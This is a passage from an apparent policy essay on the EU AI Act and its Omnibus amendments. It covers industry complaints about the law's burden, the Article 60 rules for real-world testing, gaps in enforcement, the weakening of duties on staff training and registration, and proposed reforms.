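Companies have complained that the Act is too demanding. The law firm Taylor Wessing, writing about the Omnibus while it was still a proposal, reported "widespread regulatory fatigue" and concern that Article 60's long list of conditions would discourage the innovation it was meant to support. The detailed procedures also depended on rules that the Commission had yet to adopt. The EU accepted part of this complaint in the Omnibus, which attributes the heavier-than-expected burden to the late arrival of standards and authorities, and simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized companies.

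The Act also regulates small trials more strictly than large releases. A company that wants to try a hiring tool on 500 applicants needs an approved plan and the consent of each participant. If it skips the trial, passes its own tests on stored data and releases the tool to employers who use it on 50,000 applicants, Article 60 doesn't apply and it needs neither. Van de Poel argued that such a release is itself an experiment, yet the lighter rules give a company in a hurry a reason to skip the trial.

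Critics who consider the Act too weak can point to the delays, the exemption for older systems and providers' freedom to set their own thresholds. Enforcement is also uncertain. By late July 2026, a year after the deadline for naming authorities, only five countries had fully notified the Commission of their single point of contact, and the Commission had not finished its guidance on reporting serious incidents. An understaffed authority may let plans for real-world tests through by failing to answer within 30 days.

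The European data protection authorities objected to parts of the original proposal, including plans to end companies' duty to train staff who work with AI and providers' duty to register certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept both duties but weakened them. Providers must still register these systems but give less information, and companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The change to staff training matters for values because the fairness of a tool like the tax office's depends partly on whether officers know when to distrust it.

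Both complaints have merit. Uncertainty about standards is a good reason to delay a duty for a fixed time, but not to exempt every system released in the meantime. The Act could require providers to monitor older systems while exempting those systems from the full paperwork, and could let providers repair a fault without losing the exemption. It could also relax the conditions for silent tests, which put few people at risk, and require a staged trial before the wide release of any system whose decisions are hard to reverse.
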